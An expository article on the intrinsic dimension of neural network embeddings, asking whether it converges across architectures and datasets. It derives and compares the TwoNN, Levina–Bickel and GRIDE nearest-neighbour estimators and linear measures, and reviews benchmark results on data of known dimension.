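# The intrinsic dimension of neural network embeddings, and whether it converges across architectures and datasets

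## What intrinsic dimension is and what it would mean for it to converge

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate a point locally within the set. Machine learning researchers measure it on the vectors that neural networks compute from their inputs, to gauge how complex those vectors are. Some researchers have recently reported similar values for networks with very different designs, and take this as a hint that the networks have learned a common description of their subject.

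### Embeddings and the room they sit in

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. An embedding is the list, or vector, that a chosen layer produces for one input. With an image model, researchers read off one vector per image. A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), so researchers have to choose one. They usually choose the vector for the last token because that vector carries information about all the text before it, as *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) explains.

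The ambient dimension of an embedding is the number of coordinates in its vector. The network's designers fix it in advance, so it is the same for a detailed photograph and a blank square. The image model DINO went from roughly 1,500 coordinates in its second version to 4,096 in its third, even though the complexity of photographs had not changed. Appending a thousand zeros to every embedding would raise the ambient dimension by a thousand without adding any information.

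When a sheet of paper is rolled loosely into a scroll, each point on it has three coordinates in the room. Two numbers are still enough to locate the point on the sheet: its distance from the left edge and its distance from the bottom edge. The ambient dimension is three and the intrinsic dimension is two, however the paper is bent. The definition includes the word "locally" to cover shapes like the surface of a globe, where two coordinates are enough for any small patch but no single pair works everywhere without a break. For example, longitude is undefined at the poles.

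Counting straight directions gives the wrong intrinsic dimension for the scroll. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight axes along which a cloud of points varies most, and for the scroll it finds three. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) gives this as the reason for using nonlinear methods on curved data. Linear dimension measures, which are built on PCA, are still useful, but they count the straight axes needed to capture the spread of the points, which can differ from the intrinsic dimension.

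Mathematicians have several exact definitions of dimension. The one that suits embeddings best is the pointwise dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer use. Write μ(B(x, r)) for the share of the data that falls within distance r of a point x. Then

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

On the sheet of paper, doubling a small radius quadruples the area inside it, so the share grows like r² and the limit is 2. In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) review the main definitions and conclude that they all agree on a smooth manifold, meaning a shape that looks flat up close. The choice of definition is therefore seldom the problem.

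We cannot take this limit with a finite sample, because the radius cannot shrink to zero. Binnie and colleagues conclude that a finite dataset has no intrinsic dimension of its own, a point that much applied work overlooks. A single curve can be drawn through any finite set of points, so one could always call the set one-dimensional. Only the distribution that produced the points has an intrinsic dimension. Researchers report an estimated dimension, which they compute from a sample, usually from the distances between near neighbours, and which may be wrong.

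The right answer is close to known for images from a camera moving through a room in which nothing else moves. The camera has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, so the embeddings of its pictures should ideally form a six-dimensional set. In *SeeSE3*, Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) ran frames from scanned indoor rooms through a range of image models and estimated the dimension of the embeddings. For a DINOv2 model with 768 coordinates, two standard estimators applied to the same vectors gave 9.15 and 6.41, so the estimates are not very precise. Across the seven representations in their main comparison, including raw pixels, the estimates ran from about 4 to about 11, all far closer to 6 than to 768. Chen and colleagues also tried to predict the camera's motion from the embeddings with a single linear map. For nearly every model, this did worse than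 always guessing the average motion, which suggests that the set, if it is six-dimensional, is highly curved.

### The manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis holds that high-dimensional data such as images and text lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu et al., 2021) repeats two arguments for it from a standard textbook. First, small changes in brightness or contrast turn any photograph into a similar one, so images are smoothly connected. Second, pixels drawn at random almost never form a picture, so images occupy a tiny part of the available space. The paper also estimates the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each image has 150,528 pixel values, but the estimated dimension was between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours the estimator used.

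That figure describes pixels, not embeddings, but it helps explain why researchers care about intrinsic dimension. The number of examples needed to learn a manifold grows exponentially with its intrinsic dimension and does not depend on the ambient dimension. Sampling every corner of a d-dimensional cube takes 2^d measurements, which is infeasible for d = 150,528. Many researchers therefore credit low intrinsic dimension with part of deep learning's success. It is presumably not the whole explanation, since even 30 dimensions would require 2^30, or about a billion, measurements. The hypothesis remains contested, and Pope and colleagues call it controversial even though they argue for it.

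If image data lay on a single manifold, they would have the same dimension everywhere. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, thought this implausible even for handwritten digits, since a 1 and an 8 would need to have the same number of ways to vary. They proposed instead that image data lie on a union of separate manifolds, each with its own dimension, and that class labels roughly indicate which manifold an image lies on.

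Brown and colleagues first tested whether the data fall into disconnected pieces. Common image generators cannot produce such a set, because they turn a connected cloud of random noise into images by a continuous function. If the data are in pieces, one generator per class should therefore beat a single generator with the same computing budget. On the MNIST digits, using one generator per class lowered the error score from 19.1 to 13.5, whereas splitting the digits at random raised it to 23.7. On photographs of house numbers, the random split did about as well as the split by class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, splitting by class made the score much worse, which they attributed to too few images per class. In a second, more direct test, they estimated the dimension of each class separately and found a wide spread in every dataset except the house numbers.

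If a set of embeddings is made up of pieces with different dimensions, a single estimate for the whole set combines those dimensions. Two models could then have the same overall estimate even though their pieces have different dimensions.

### Which data?

An embedding depends on the model's architecture, its trained weights, and the input. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that two different models have only the input in common. Data affect the embedding in two ways. Training data affect it through the weights, while evaluation data are the inputs whose embeddings the researcher measures.

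Evaluation data alone can greatly change the estimated intrinsic dimension. In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026), the experimenters used a language model to generate 3,000 variations on a text from PubMed, the medical literature database, and estimated the dimension of the variations' embeddings. The estimate rose with the temperature, the setting that controls how random the language model's output is, because the texts became more varied. When the small model Llama-3.2-1B generated the variations, the estimate ranged from 4 to 32, although the embeddings always had 768 coordinates.

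"Converges across datasets" could therefore mean two things. One is that a single model gives the same dimension on any data, which the PubMed experiment gives no reason to believe. The other, which is the interesting one, is that models trained on different data give the same dimension on the same evaluation data. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) test this in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* by running 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, with varied training sets, on shared collections of structures. The comparison is still not quite equal, because a given molecule may closely resemble one model's training data and be very unlike another's.

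### Three claims under one word

"Convergence" is ambiguous too. The most modest claim is that different models' embeddings of the same inputs have the same intrinsic dimension, which can be checked without a theory of what the models have learned. Edamadaka and colleagues report something like this, with models of different architectures giving dimensions within a fairly narrow range on each of their datasets.

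Another claim is that the number settles as models grow or improve. This involves comparing small models with large ones, or weak models with strong ones, rather than comparing different designs. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that the internal vectors language models pass through while reasoning have an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25, whatever the size of the model. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that the dimension in their image models, measured over small neighbourhoods, falls as the models and their training sets grow. A number that is still falling has not settled, although people may call both findings convergence. When it does settle, it might do so at different values in different families of model.

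The strongest claim is that the models share the same structure, usually called alignment, so that inputs close together in one model's embeddings are also close together in another's. One common measure of alignment is neighbour overlap, the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over inputs. Perfect alignment, with every distance matching, would make the intrinsic dimensions equal, but two models with equal intrinsic dimensions can still place different inputs close together.

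A narrow band of intrinsic dimensions across models is not enough to show that the models share the same structure. Edamadaka and colleagues take such a band to suggest that their models "share a universal, relatively low-dimensional structure", though they also measure alignment separately, so their case does not rest on dimension alone. Dimension and alignment may still be linked in practice. Yu and colleagues found that image models with lower local dimension also align better with one another, but this is a correlation across models and does not establish the cause.

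Much of the expectation that models will converge comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different objectives and training data, even images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The argument is that images and text are both projections of the same world, so a model that gets good enough at either will recover the same underlying reality. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, bigger models are more likely to reach the best representation if there is one, and training tends to find simple solutions. Among 78 image models, those that did better on a set of test tasks were also more alike, and language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with image models. But the alignment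 between language and vision reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remainder is noise or real disagreement. Others have since disputed how far the hypothesis holds, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a revised version. The hypothesis concerns distances between inputs, so it is a claim about shared structure and does not predict any particular intrinsic dimension.

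### A different quantity with the same name

"Intrinsic dimension" also has a second meaning in research on neural networks, which concerns training rather than embeddings. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, used the term for the number of parameters that must be adjustable to train a network. Their toy example has 1,000 adjustable numbers and ten requirements: the first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. The solutions fill a flat space of 990 dimensions, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10, one for each requirement. For a real network, they restricted training to a random slice through the space of weights and increased the slice's dimension until performance reached 90% of normal. A digit classifier with 199,210 weights needed only about 750 dimensions. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension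 of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) later defined the idea rigorously as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set of solutions with probability one.

This quantity describes a set of good weights, whereas the intrinsic dimension of embeddings describes a set of vectors that one fixed network computes. Findings about the two could be confused. Li and colleagues compared 20 digit classifiers whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 24, and the number of dimensions needed changed by a factor of only 1.33, which a reader could mistake for convergence of embeddings across architectures. Recent papers also use the term in this sense. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applies it to language models by varying how many parameters fine-tuning may adjust. Shoaib and Li (2026), in *Measuring trainable degrees of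 freedom in materials graph neural networks*, apply it to networks that predict the properties of materials, which are closely related to some of the models that Edamadaka and colleagues compared. They found that as a network gets wider, the number of trainable directions it needs can rise even while their fraction of the total stays steady. This result is about training, and the dimension of the same network's embeddings could rise or fall.

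## How nearest-neighbour distances give a dimension

The pointwise dimension is a limit as the radius shrinks to zero, but a finite sample has no arbitrarily close neighbours. The TwoNN, Levina–Bickel and GRIDE estimators therefore compare two small radii. They differ mainly in which neighbours they use.

### Counting points in a ball

Close to any point on a smooth d-dimensional manifold, the data look like points scattered evenly over a flat d-dimensional patch. Write ρ for the number of points per unit of volume, and V_d for the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 (π for a disc, 4π/3 for an ordinary ball). The expected number of points within distance r is then

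$$n(r) \approx \rho\, V_d\, r^d.$$

Both ρ and d are unknown, but dividing the counts at two radii cancels ρ. If a ball of radius 1 holds 10 points and a ball of radius 1.2 holds 25, then 1.2^d = 2.5, so d = log 2.5 / log 1.2, or about 5.

An older measure, the correlation dimension, applies this directly. One counts the pairs of points closer together than r, plots the logarithm of the count against log r, and takes the slope of the straight part. Choosing the straight part can be difficult. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, tried the method on 481 video frames of a rotating hand and found two straight parts, which gave dimensions of 3.9 and 19.7.

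Nearest-neighbour methods fix the number of neighbours and measure the radius that contains them. For a given point, let r_k be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. If the density is constant out to that distance, the k − 1 nearer neighbours are uniformly distributed in the ball of radius r_k. The probability that a randomly chosen one of them lies within distance r of the point is then (r/r_k)^d, the ratio of the volumes of the balls of radius r and r_k, where d is the intrinsic dimension. This probability doesn't depend on the density or the ambient dimension, and all three estimators use it to estimate d.

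### TwoNN

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, took the smallest possible case, k = 2. Only one neighbour is then nearer than the k-th. Let q = r₂/r₁ be the ratio of the two distances. The ratio is greater than x exactly when r₁ is less than r₂/x, which has probability (1/x)^d. Therefore

$$P(q \le x) = 1 - x^{-d}.$$

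Facco and colleagues derived this law differently, from the volumes between successive neighbours. The ball out to the first neighbour has volume v₁ = V_d r₁^d, and the shell between the first and second has volume v₂ = V_d(r₂^d − r₁^d). If points fall independently at a constant average density (a Poisson process), v₁ and v₂ are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. Their ratio v₂/v₁ is then at most t with probability t/(1 + t), whatever the dimension. The dimension enters only when this ratio of volumes is converted to a ratio of distances. Since v₂/v₁ = q^d − 1, setting t = x^d − 1 gives the probability that q is at most x, which is again 1 − x^(−d).

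Setting the probability to one half gives the median ratio, 2^(1/d), which is 1.414 for d = 2, about 1.149 for d = 5 and about 1.072 for d = 10. High-dimensional balls have nearly all their volume close to the surface, so the nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. *Twins* (2026) gives a TwoNN estimate of about 15 for the 768-coordinate embeddings of SigLIP, an image model. If that is right, then for a typical image the second neighbour is only 4.7% farther away than the first. For d = 20 the figure is 3.5%, so distinguishing 15 dimensions from 20 requires distinguishing two rather similar sets of ratios.

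Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, inverts the median relation to estimate the dimension from a single observed ratio q, as d = log 2 / log q. An estimate from one ratio is unreliable, so many ratios are combined, in one of two standard ways.

Facco and colleagues fitted a line. Write F(q) for the share of ratios that are no larger than q. The law above rearranges to

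$$-\log\bigl(1 - F(q)\bigr) = d \,\log q,$$

so a plot of the left side against log q should be a straight line through the origin with slope d. The procedure is to compute q for every point, sort the N ratios in increasing order, assign the i-th the value F = i/N, and fit the slope by least squares. The largest ratios are the least reliable, since they tend to come from points in sparse regions where the density is far from constant. Facco and colleagues discard the top 10%. On a uniform 14-dimensional cube this hardly mattered (14.09 with all the points, 13.91 without the top tenth). On a 20-dimensional distribution with many far-flung points, it moved the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

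The other way is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. Differentiating the law gives the probability density d·q^(−d−1), so the log-likelihood of N independent ratios is N log d − (d + 1) Σ log qᵢ. Its derivative with respect to d is zero when

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q_i}.$$

The average log ratio estimates 1/d. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) replaces N with N − 1 in the numerator of the estimate of d, which removes a small upward bias. The estimate then has a standard deviation of d/√(N − 2), or about 1% of d with 10,000 points. This figure covers only random variation under the model's assumptions, and errors from noise and from sparse sampling in high dimensions can be far larger.

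TwoNN's main attraction is that it assumes constant density and a flat manifold only out to each point's second neighbour. It also assumes that the ratios are independent, which is not quite true because nearby points share neighbours.

### Five ratios worked through

Suppose a sample gave these five ratios, already sorted.

| Ratio q | log q | F = i/5 | −log(1 − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.039 | 0.2 | 0.223 |
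| 1.08 | 0.077 | 0.4 | 0.511 |
| 1.15 | 0.140 | 0.6 | 0.916 |
| 1.25 | 0.223 | 0.8 | 1.609 |
| 1.50 | 0.405 | 1.0 | infinite |

The logarithms add up to 0.885, so maximum likelihood gives 5/0.885 = 5.65, or 4/0.885 = 4.52 with the correction for bias. The median ratio is 1.15, which gives log 2 / log 1.15 = 4.96. For the line fit, the last point must be left out because its height is infinite, and the other four give a slope of 6.97. These four defensible estimates from the same five numbers range from 4.5 to 7. That spread is roughly what one should expect, since the standard deviation for N = 5 is d/√3, more than half of d. With thousands of points from data that fit the model, the methods agree closely.

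Changing the largest ratio from 1.50 to 3 leaves the median and the line fit unchanged but lowers the uncorrected maximum-likelihood estimate from 5.65 to 3.17. A few isolated points can have the same effect in a real dataset. "TwoNN" estimates in two papers may therefore differ because one comes from a line fitted to the lower 90% of the ratios and the other from the maximum-likelihood formula applied to all of them.

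### Levina–Bickel: k neighbours at once

TwoNN uses one ratio per point. The Levina–Bickel estimator, which is thirteen years older, uses k − 1 of them. Each of the k − 1 nearer neighbours lies within distance r with probability (r/r_k)^d, so each log(r_k/r_j) behaves like an exponential variable with mean 1/d. Average them and invert:

$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_{k-1})}.$$

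*Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020) derives the formula in essentially this way, by rescaling the distances so that r_k = 1. Levina and Bickel themselves fixed a radius R and treated the neighbours as arrivals while a ball grows from 0 to R. The arrival rate at radius t is the density times the surface area of the ball, ρV_d·d·t^(d−1). For n neighbours at distances r₁ to r_n, the log-likelihood is

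$$\ell(d,\rho) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\bigl(\rho V_d\, d\, r_j^{\,d-1}\bigr) - \rho V_d R^d.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero gives ρV_d R^d = n, so the expected count equals the observed count. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero and substituting for ρ shows that 1/d is the average of log(R/r_j). Replacing R with r_k gives the formula above.

This gives a separate estimate at every point, which is useful if the dimension varies from place to place, but each estimate is rough. Its variance is about d²/(k − 3), so even with k = 20 its standard deviation is about a quarter of d. To get one number for a dataset, Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates over all the points, and then over every k from 10 to 20.

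David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out in an online comment that this average is the wrong one. If all the points share one dimension, the likelihoods multiply, so it is the log ratios that should be pooled. This amounts to averaging the inverses of the local estimates and then inverting the result:

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\hat d_k(x_i)}\right]^{-1}.$$

With k = 2, the local estimate is 1/log q, so the five ratios above give 25.5, 13.0, 7.2, 4.5 and 2.5. Their plain average is 10.5, but the corrected average is 5.65. This equals the maximum-likelihood TwoNN estimate because that form of TwoNN is the corrected Levina–Bickel estimator with k = 2.

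Under the model, plain averaging inflates the result by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2). The inflation is infinite at k = 2, 100% at k = 3, 12.5% at k = 10 and about 1% at k = 100. Not everyone uses the correction. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) still describes the global estimate as an average of the local ones. Yu and colleagues used the plain average in their study of image models, though the inflation should be slight in their main analysis, which had k = 100. *The intrinsic dimensionality of spectro-polarimetric data*, which applies the estimator to measurements of polarised light, reports almost the same value from both averages but finds that the corrected one behaves better at small k. The two averages also differ when the true dimension varies across the data, because the corrected average gives more weight to the low-dimensional parts.

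### GRIDE: changing the scale

A TwoNN estimate describes the data at one distance scale, the typical distance to a second neighbour, which shrinks as more points are collected. At very short distances, measurement noise spreads the points in every direction, so a noisy curve has the same dimension as the space around it. To measure the dimension at coarser scales, Facco and colleagues apply TwoNN to a random half of the points, then a quarter, and so on, because neighbours are farther apart in smaller subsets. But the coarsest estimates, which are often the most relevant, come from very few points.

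Denti and colleagues kept all the points and used more distant neighbours. Their estimator, GRIDE, takes the ratio q = r_{n₂}/r_{n₁} for any two ranks n₁ < n₂. The n₂ − 1 neighbours inside the ball of radius r_{n₂} each take up a share of its volume that is uniform between 0 and 1, where a neighbour's share means (r/r_{n₂})^d. The share belonging to neighbour n₁ is the n₁-th smallest of these uniform numbers, and it equals q^(−d). The distribution of the n₁-th smallest of a set of uniform numbers is a textbook result, and converting it from shares to ratios gives the density

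$$f(q) = \frac{d\,(q^d-1)^{\,n_2-n_1-1}}{q^{\,(n_2-1)d+1}\;B(n_2-n_1,\,n_1)}, \qquad q>1,$$

where B is the Beta function, here only a constant that makes the total probability 1. With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 the density reduces to d·q^(−d−1), the TwoNN law.

No closed formula exists for the d that maximises the likelihood in general. One solves

$$\frac{N}{d} + (n_2-n_1-1)\sum_i \frac{q_i^d \log q_i}{q_i^d-1} - (n_2-1)\sum_i \log q_i = 0$$

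numerically. This is easy, because the log-likelihood is concave and so has a single peak. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis that includes a derivation of GRIDE, reports that repeatedly halving an interval from 0.001 to 1,000 finds the answer in a fraction of a second.

Denti and colleagues recommend n₂ = 2n₁, so the ranks are (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 8) and so on. With that choice the distribution of q^(−d) is symmetric about one half, so the median ratio is 2^(1/d) at every scale, just as for TwoNN. The standard deviation of q^(−d) falls from 0.29 for ranks (1, 2) to 0.035 for ranks (100, 200), so each ratio carries much more information about d at the higher ranks. But the density must then be roughly constant, and the manifold roughly flat, over a ball containing 200 neighbours instead of two. Levina–Bickel with k = 200 needs the same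 assumption, but it uses all 200 distances at each point, so its estimate degrades more when neighbourhoods overlap and the ratios are no longer independent.

Denti and colleagues tried both approaches on 5,000 points from a spiral in three dimensions, with noise added to every coordinate. One parameter generates the spiral, so its dimension is 1. TwoNN on the full set gave 2.99. Keeping only a thousandth of the data brought TwoNN down to 1.7, but a thousandth of the data is five points, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 4.4. GRIDE gave 2.70 for ranks (100, 200), 1.56 for (250, 500) and 0.997 for (750, 1500). I would not take its confidence intervals literally, though: 

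the last of them runs from 0.996 to 0.998, which excludes the true value of 1, probably because neighbourhoods of 1,500 points in a set of 5,000 overlap heavily.

### Linear measures

Many papers report a linear measure of dimension alongside the neighbour-based one, or instead of it. Linear measures start from the covariance matrix of the embeddings, whose eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D are the variances along the principal axes. Here D is the ambient dimension.

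The simplest measure is the smallest number of principal components that together explain a chosen share of the variance, often 90% or 95%. Binnie and colleagues list several other rules. One counts the eigenvalues above a set fraction of the largest, another counts those above the mean, and a third counts those before the first large gap between successive eigenvalues. They warn that the result can depend heavily on the threshold.

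The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals m. If one eigenvalue dwarfs the others, it is close to 1.

Eigenvalue entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where the shares of variance pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ are treated as probabilities. Its exponential, e^H, can be read as an effective number of axes, and is again m for m equal eigenvalues. It is never smaller than the participation ratio, because it gives more weight to the minor axes. For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 2, e^H is 2.4, and the 90% cutoff is 3.

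On curved data, all of these can exceed the intrinsic dimension by any amount. Take the closed curve with coordinates

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 50t,\ \sin 50t),$$

with t spread evenly from 0 to 2π. One number locates a point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. But its 100 coordinates all have the same variance and no linear correlation with one another, so the participation ratio and e^H are both exactly 100. With a sample dense enough that each point's nearest neighbours lie along the curve, TwoNN would give about 1.

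In *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation*, Basile, Acevedo and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller version of this comparison on 5,000 points from a flat spiral whose two coordinates have a squared linear correlation of only 0.01. After rescaling to equal variance, the data have a participation ratio of 1.98, nearly the same as for two unrelated variables. TwoNN gave 1.01 for the spiral and 2.02 for unrelated variables. The rolled-up sheet of paper, a standard test shape known as the Swiss roll, gives a similar result in three dimensions. Its participation ratio is close to 3 if it is about equally wide in all three directions, but Facco and colleagues got 2.01 from 2,500 points using TwoNN, and Levina and Bickel got 2.1 from 1,000 points.

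Linear measures can also fall below the intrinsic dimension. Levina and Bickel generated five-dimensional Gaussian clouds with the same correlation between every pair of coordinates. At a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 3 and four copies of 0.5, which makes the participation ratio 2.5. Their estimator did not drop until the correlation was very close to 1, because a stretched cloud still fills five dimensions locally. A linear estimate well above the neighbour-based one therefore suggests curvature, while one well below it means that a few directions hold most of the variance.

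### Measuring a network

To apply any of this to a network, a researcher has to make several choices before the first distance.

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of model. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, measured every block of ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences. In the largest model, the TwoNN estimate peaked at about 32 in the early layers and then fell to between 5 and 7. A layer that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor can raise this estimate, but not the intrinsic dimension itself. Comparing one model's early layer with another's middle layer would reveal little about the models. Sensible options are to compare whole profiles at matching relative depths, or to pick a layer with the same role in each network. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling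 laws for amplitude surrogates*, used the last hidden layer of networks that predict the outcomes of particle collisions. The TwoNN estimates matched the 3n − 4 degrees of freedom that physics gives for n outgoing particles.

The next step is pooling, which combines the vectors a network produces for one input into a single vector. A transformer produces one vector per token, and a model of molecules commonly produces one per atom, so inputs of different sizes give arrays of different sizes. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over the tokens to get one vector per protein, which makes it possible to compute distances between proteins of different lengths. Taking the last token's vector instead gives a different set of points, which may have a different dimension. For molecules, adding up the atoms' vectors instead of averaging them makes the result grow with the number of atoms, so a molecule's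 nearest neighbours may simply be molecules of the same size. Treating every atom as a data point avoids pooling, but the estimate then describes the variety of atomic surroundings rather than the variety of molecules.

Normalisation is easy to get wrong. Multiplying all the embeddings by one constant doesn't change the estimate, because the estimators use only ratios of distances. Rescaling each coordinate separately, for example to equal variance, doesn't change the intrinsic dimension, but it can change which points are neighbours and therefore the estimate. Dividing each vector by its own length removes length as a coordinate, which can lower the intrinsic dimension by at most one. The most serious mistake is to use cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, which is half the *squared* straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1. Squaring the distances doubles every log ratio, so using cosine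 distances in TwoNN halves the estimate.

Duplicates must be removed before the calculation, because two identical embeddings have r₁ = 0, which makes the ratio infinite or undefined. Near-copies, such as two crops of one photograph, cause a less obvious error because their ratios are finite, but large enough to lower the estimate. For example, 100 embeddings whose log ratios average 0.1 give a maximum-likelihood estimate of 10. If two of them are replaced by near-copies, each a thousand times closer to the other than to anything else, the estimate falls to about 4.2. A line fit that leaves out the largest tenth of the ratios would barely change.

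Valeriani and colleagues used about 25,000 proteins and 90,000 images, enough to make the random error negligible. It is also important to compare models on the same inputs, and the same number of them. Neighbours are closer together in a larger sample, so using different sample sizes means measuring the models at different scales.

The last step is to plot the estimate against scale, by running either TwoNN on ever smaller subsets or GRIDE at ever higher ranks. The usual horizontal axis for GRIDE is the logarithm of N divided by the average of the two ranks, which puts fine scales on the right. A flat stretch, or plateau, suggests a dimension that does not depend on scale. Facco and colleagues found a plateau for 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, each with 784 pixels. The estimate stayed at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images but was higher for the full set, which they attributed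 to noise. A plateau does not always appear. In Yu and colleagues' image models, the estimate fell steadily as k grew. When this happens, a dimension can't be compared with other results unless its k and sample size are reported.

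## Tests of the estimators on data of known dimension

Researchers test estimators by generating points from a shape whose dimension they know. The estimates have both random error, which varies from sample to sample, and bias, which repeating the test does not remove. For high-dimensional data, the bias is much larger than the random error.

### Too few points

Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator (with k = 20) on points sampled uniformly from balls of increasing dimension, using 20 datasets of 5,000 points for each dimension. Both estimators underestimated the true dimension, and the error grew steeply as that dimension rose. Changing k did not eliminate the underestimation. The estimates for a 50-dimensional ball barely changed when it was placed in spaces of higher and higher dimension.

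This happens because the points are too sparse in a high-dimensional space. With N points in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, the point nearest to the centre is typically at a distance of about N^(−1/d). For 5,000 points, that is 0.014 in two dimensions, 0.43 in ten and 0.84 in fifty. With 50,000 points in ten dimensions, it is still 0.34. Halving the distance takes 2^d times as many points, which is 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions and about 10^15 times as many in fifty. Even the nearest neighbours are therefore far away, so the estimators' assumption of a small, flat, evenly filled patch fails.

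The size of the error is easy to calculate for a sphere. Scatter points evenly over a d-dimensional sphere of radius 1 and measure straight-line distances from one of them. The density of points at distance r is proportional to

$$r^{d-1}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{4}\right)^{(d-2)/2}.$$

The estimators ignore the second factor. It is close to 1 when r is small, but not in high dimensions, where both r and the exponent are large. With 5,000 points, the number of points around the typical nearest-neighbour distance grows like r^9.5 on a ten-dimensional sphere, r^34 on a fifty-dimensional one and r^55 on a hundred-dimensional one, and TwoNN should return roughly these exponents as its estimates. Doubling the true dimension from 50 to 100 would therefore raise the estimate by only about 60%.

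The random error is much smaller than the bias. If the ratios were independent, it would be about d/√N, which is 0.7 for d = 50 and N = 5,000, where the bias is about 16. A narrow error bar therefore shows only that another sample would give a similarly biased estimate. Small samples can also be noisier than the formula suggests. Under the formula, the variance should be 8 times as large at 625 points as at 5,000, but when Binnie and colleagues drew repeated samples from a ten-dimensional sphere, the median ratio across estimators was 15.3.

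Edges add to the bias. In a fifty-dimensional ball, half of the points lie in the outermost 1.4% of the radius, where they have few neighbours on one side. The share of points near an edge also depends on the shape, however. Binnie and colleagues give the example of a cylinder made by stretching a sphere along a line segment, where this share is the same in every dimension.

### A benchmark of thirteen estimators

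Binnie and colleagues ran 13 estimators on 24 standard shapes with dimensions from 1 to 70, using between 625 and 5,000 points. For each estimator, they compared the best setting for each shape with one fixed setting that worked reasonably on most shapes. The comparison matters because nobody can choose the best setting without already knowing the dimension. Local PCA, which counts the large principal components in each neighbourhood, did very well with the best settings. On a curved 12-dimensional shape with 5,000 points, it gave exactly 12 with the best setting but 23 with the fixed one.

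TwoNN and GRIDE needed little tuning. On shapes of fewer than six dimensions, they were often accurate with only 625 or 1,250 points, whereas the Levina–Bickel estimator needed 2,500 or 5,000 to do as well. Most estimators did poorly above six dimensions, and adding points improved them only slowly. DANCo and ESS, which both use the angles between neighbours, did best in high dimensions. No estimator did consistently well on the shapes with strong curvature or uneven density.

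Most of the errors were underestimates, but Binnie and colleagues found an exception. SO(4), the set of all rotations of four-dimensional space, has six dimensions. They compared it with a six-dimensional sphere, using 2,500 points from each. As k grew, the Levina–Bickel estimate settled above 6 for the rotations and below 6 for the sphere. A correction fitted to spheres would therefore make the estimate for rotations worse. Papers on neural networks often treat their estimates as lower bounds on the true dimension, and this result shows that doing so is unsafe.

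### Noise, curvature, density and clusters

Noise makes ratios of distances too close to 1, which raises the estimate. Random noise with standard deviation σ in each of D coordinates adds about 2σ²D to the squared distance between any two points. For σ = 0.01 and D = 768, that is 0.15. Two neighbours at true distances of 0.1 and 0.2 then appear at about 0.40 and 0.44. Their ratio drops from 2 to 1.09, and the dimension it implies rises from 1 to about 8. Binnie and colleagues found that noise of this size substantially changed some estimators' results when the ambient dimension was well above the intrinsic one. Outliers did much less harm, as multiplying the coordinates of 125 points out of 2,500 by random factors between 3 and 6 hardly affected most estimators.

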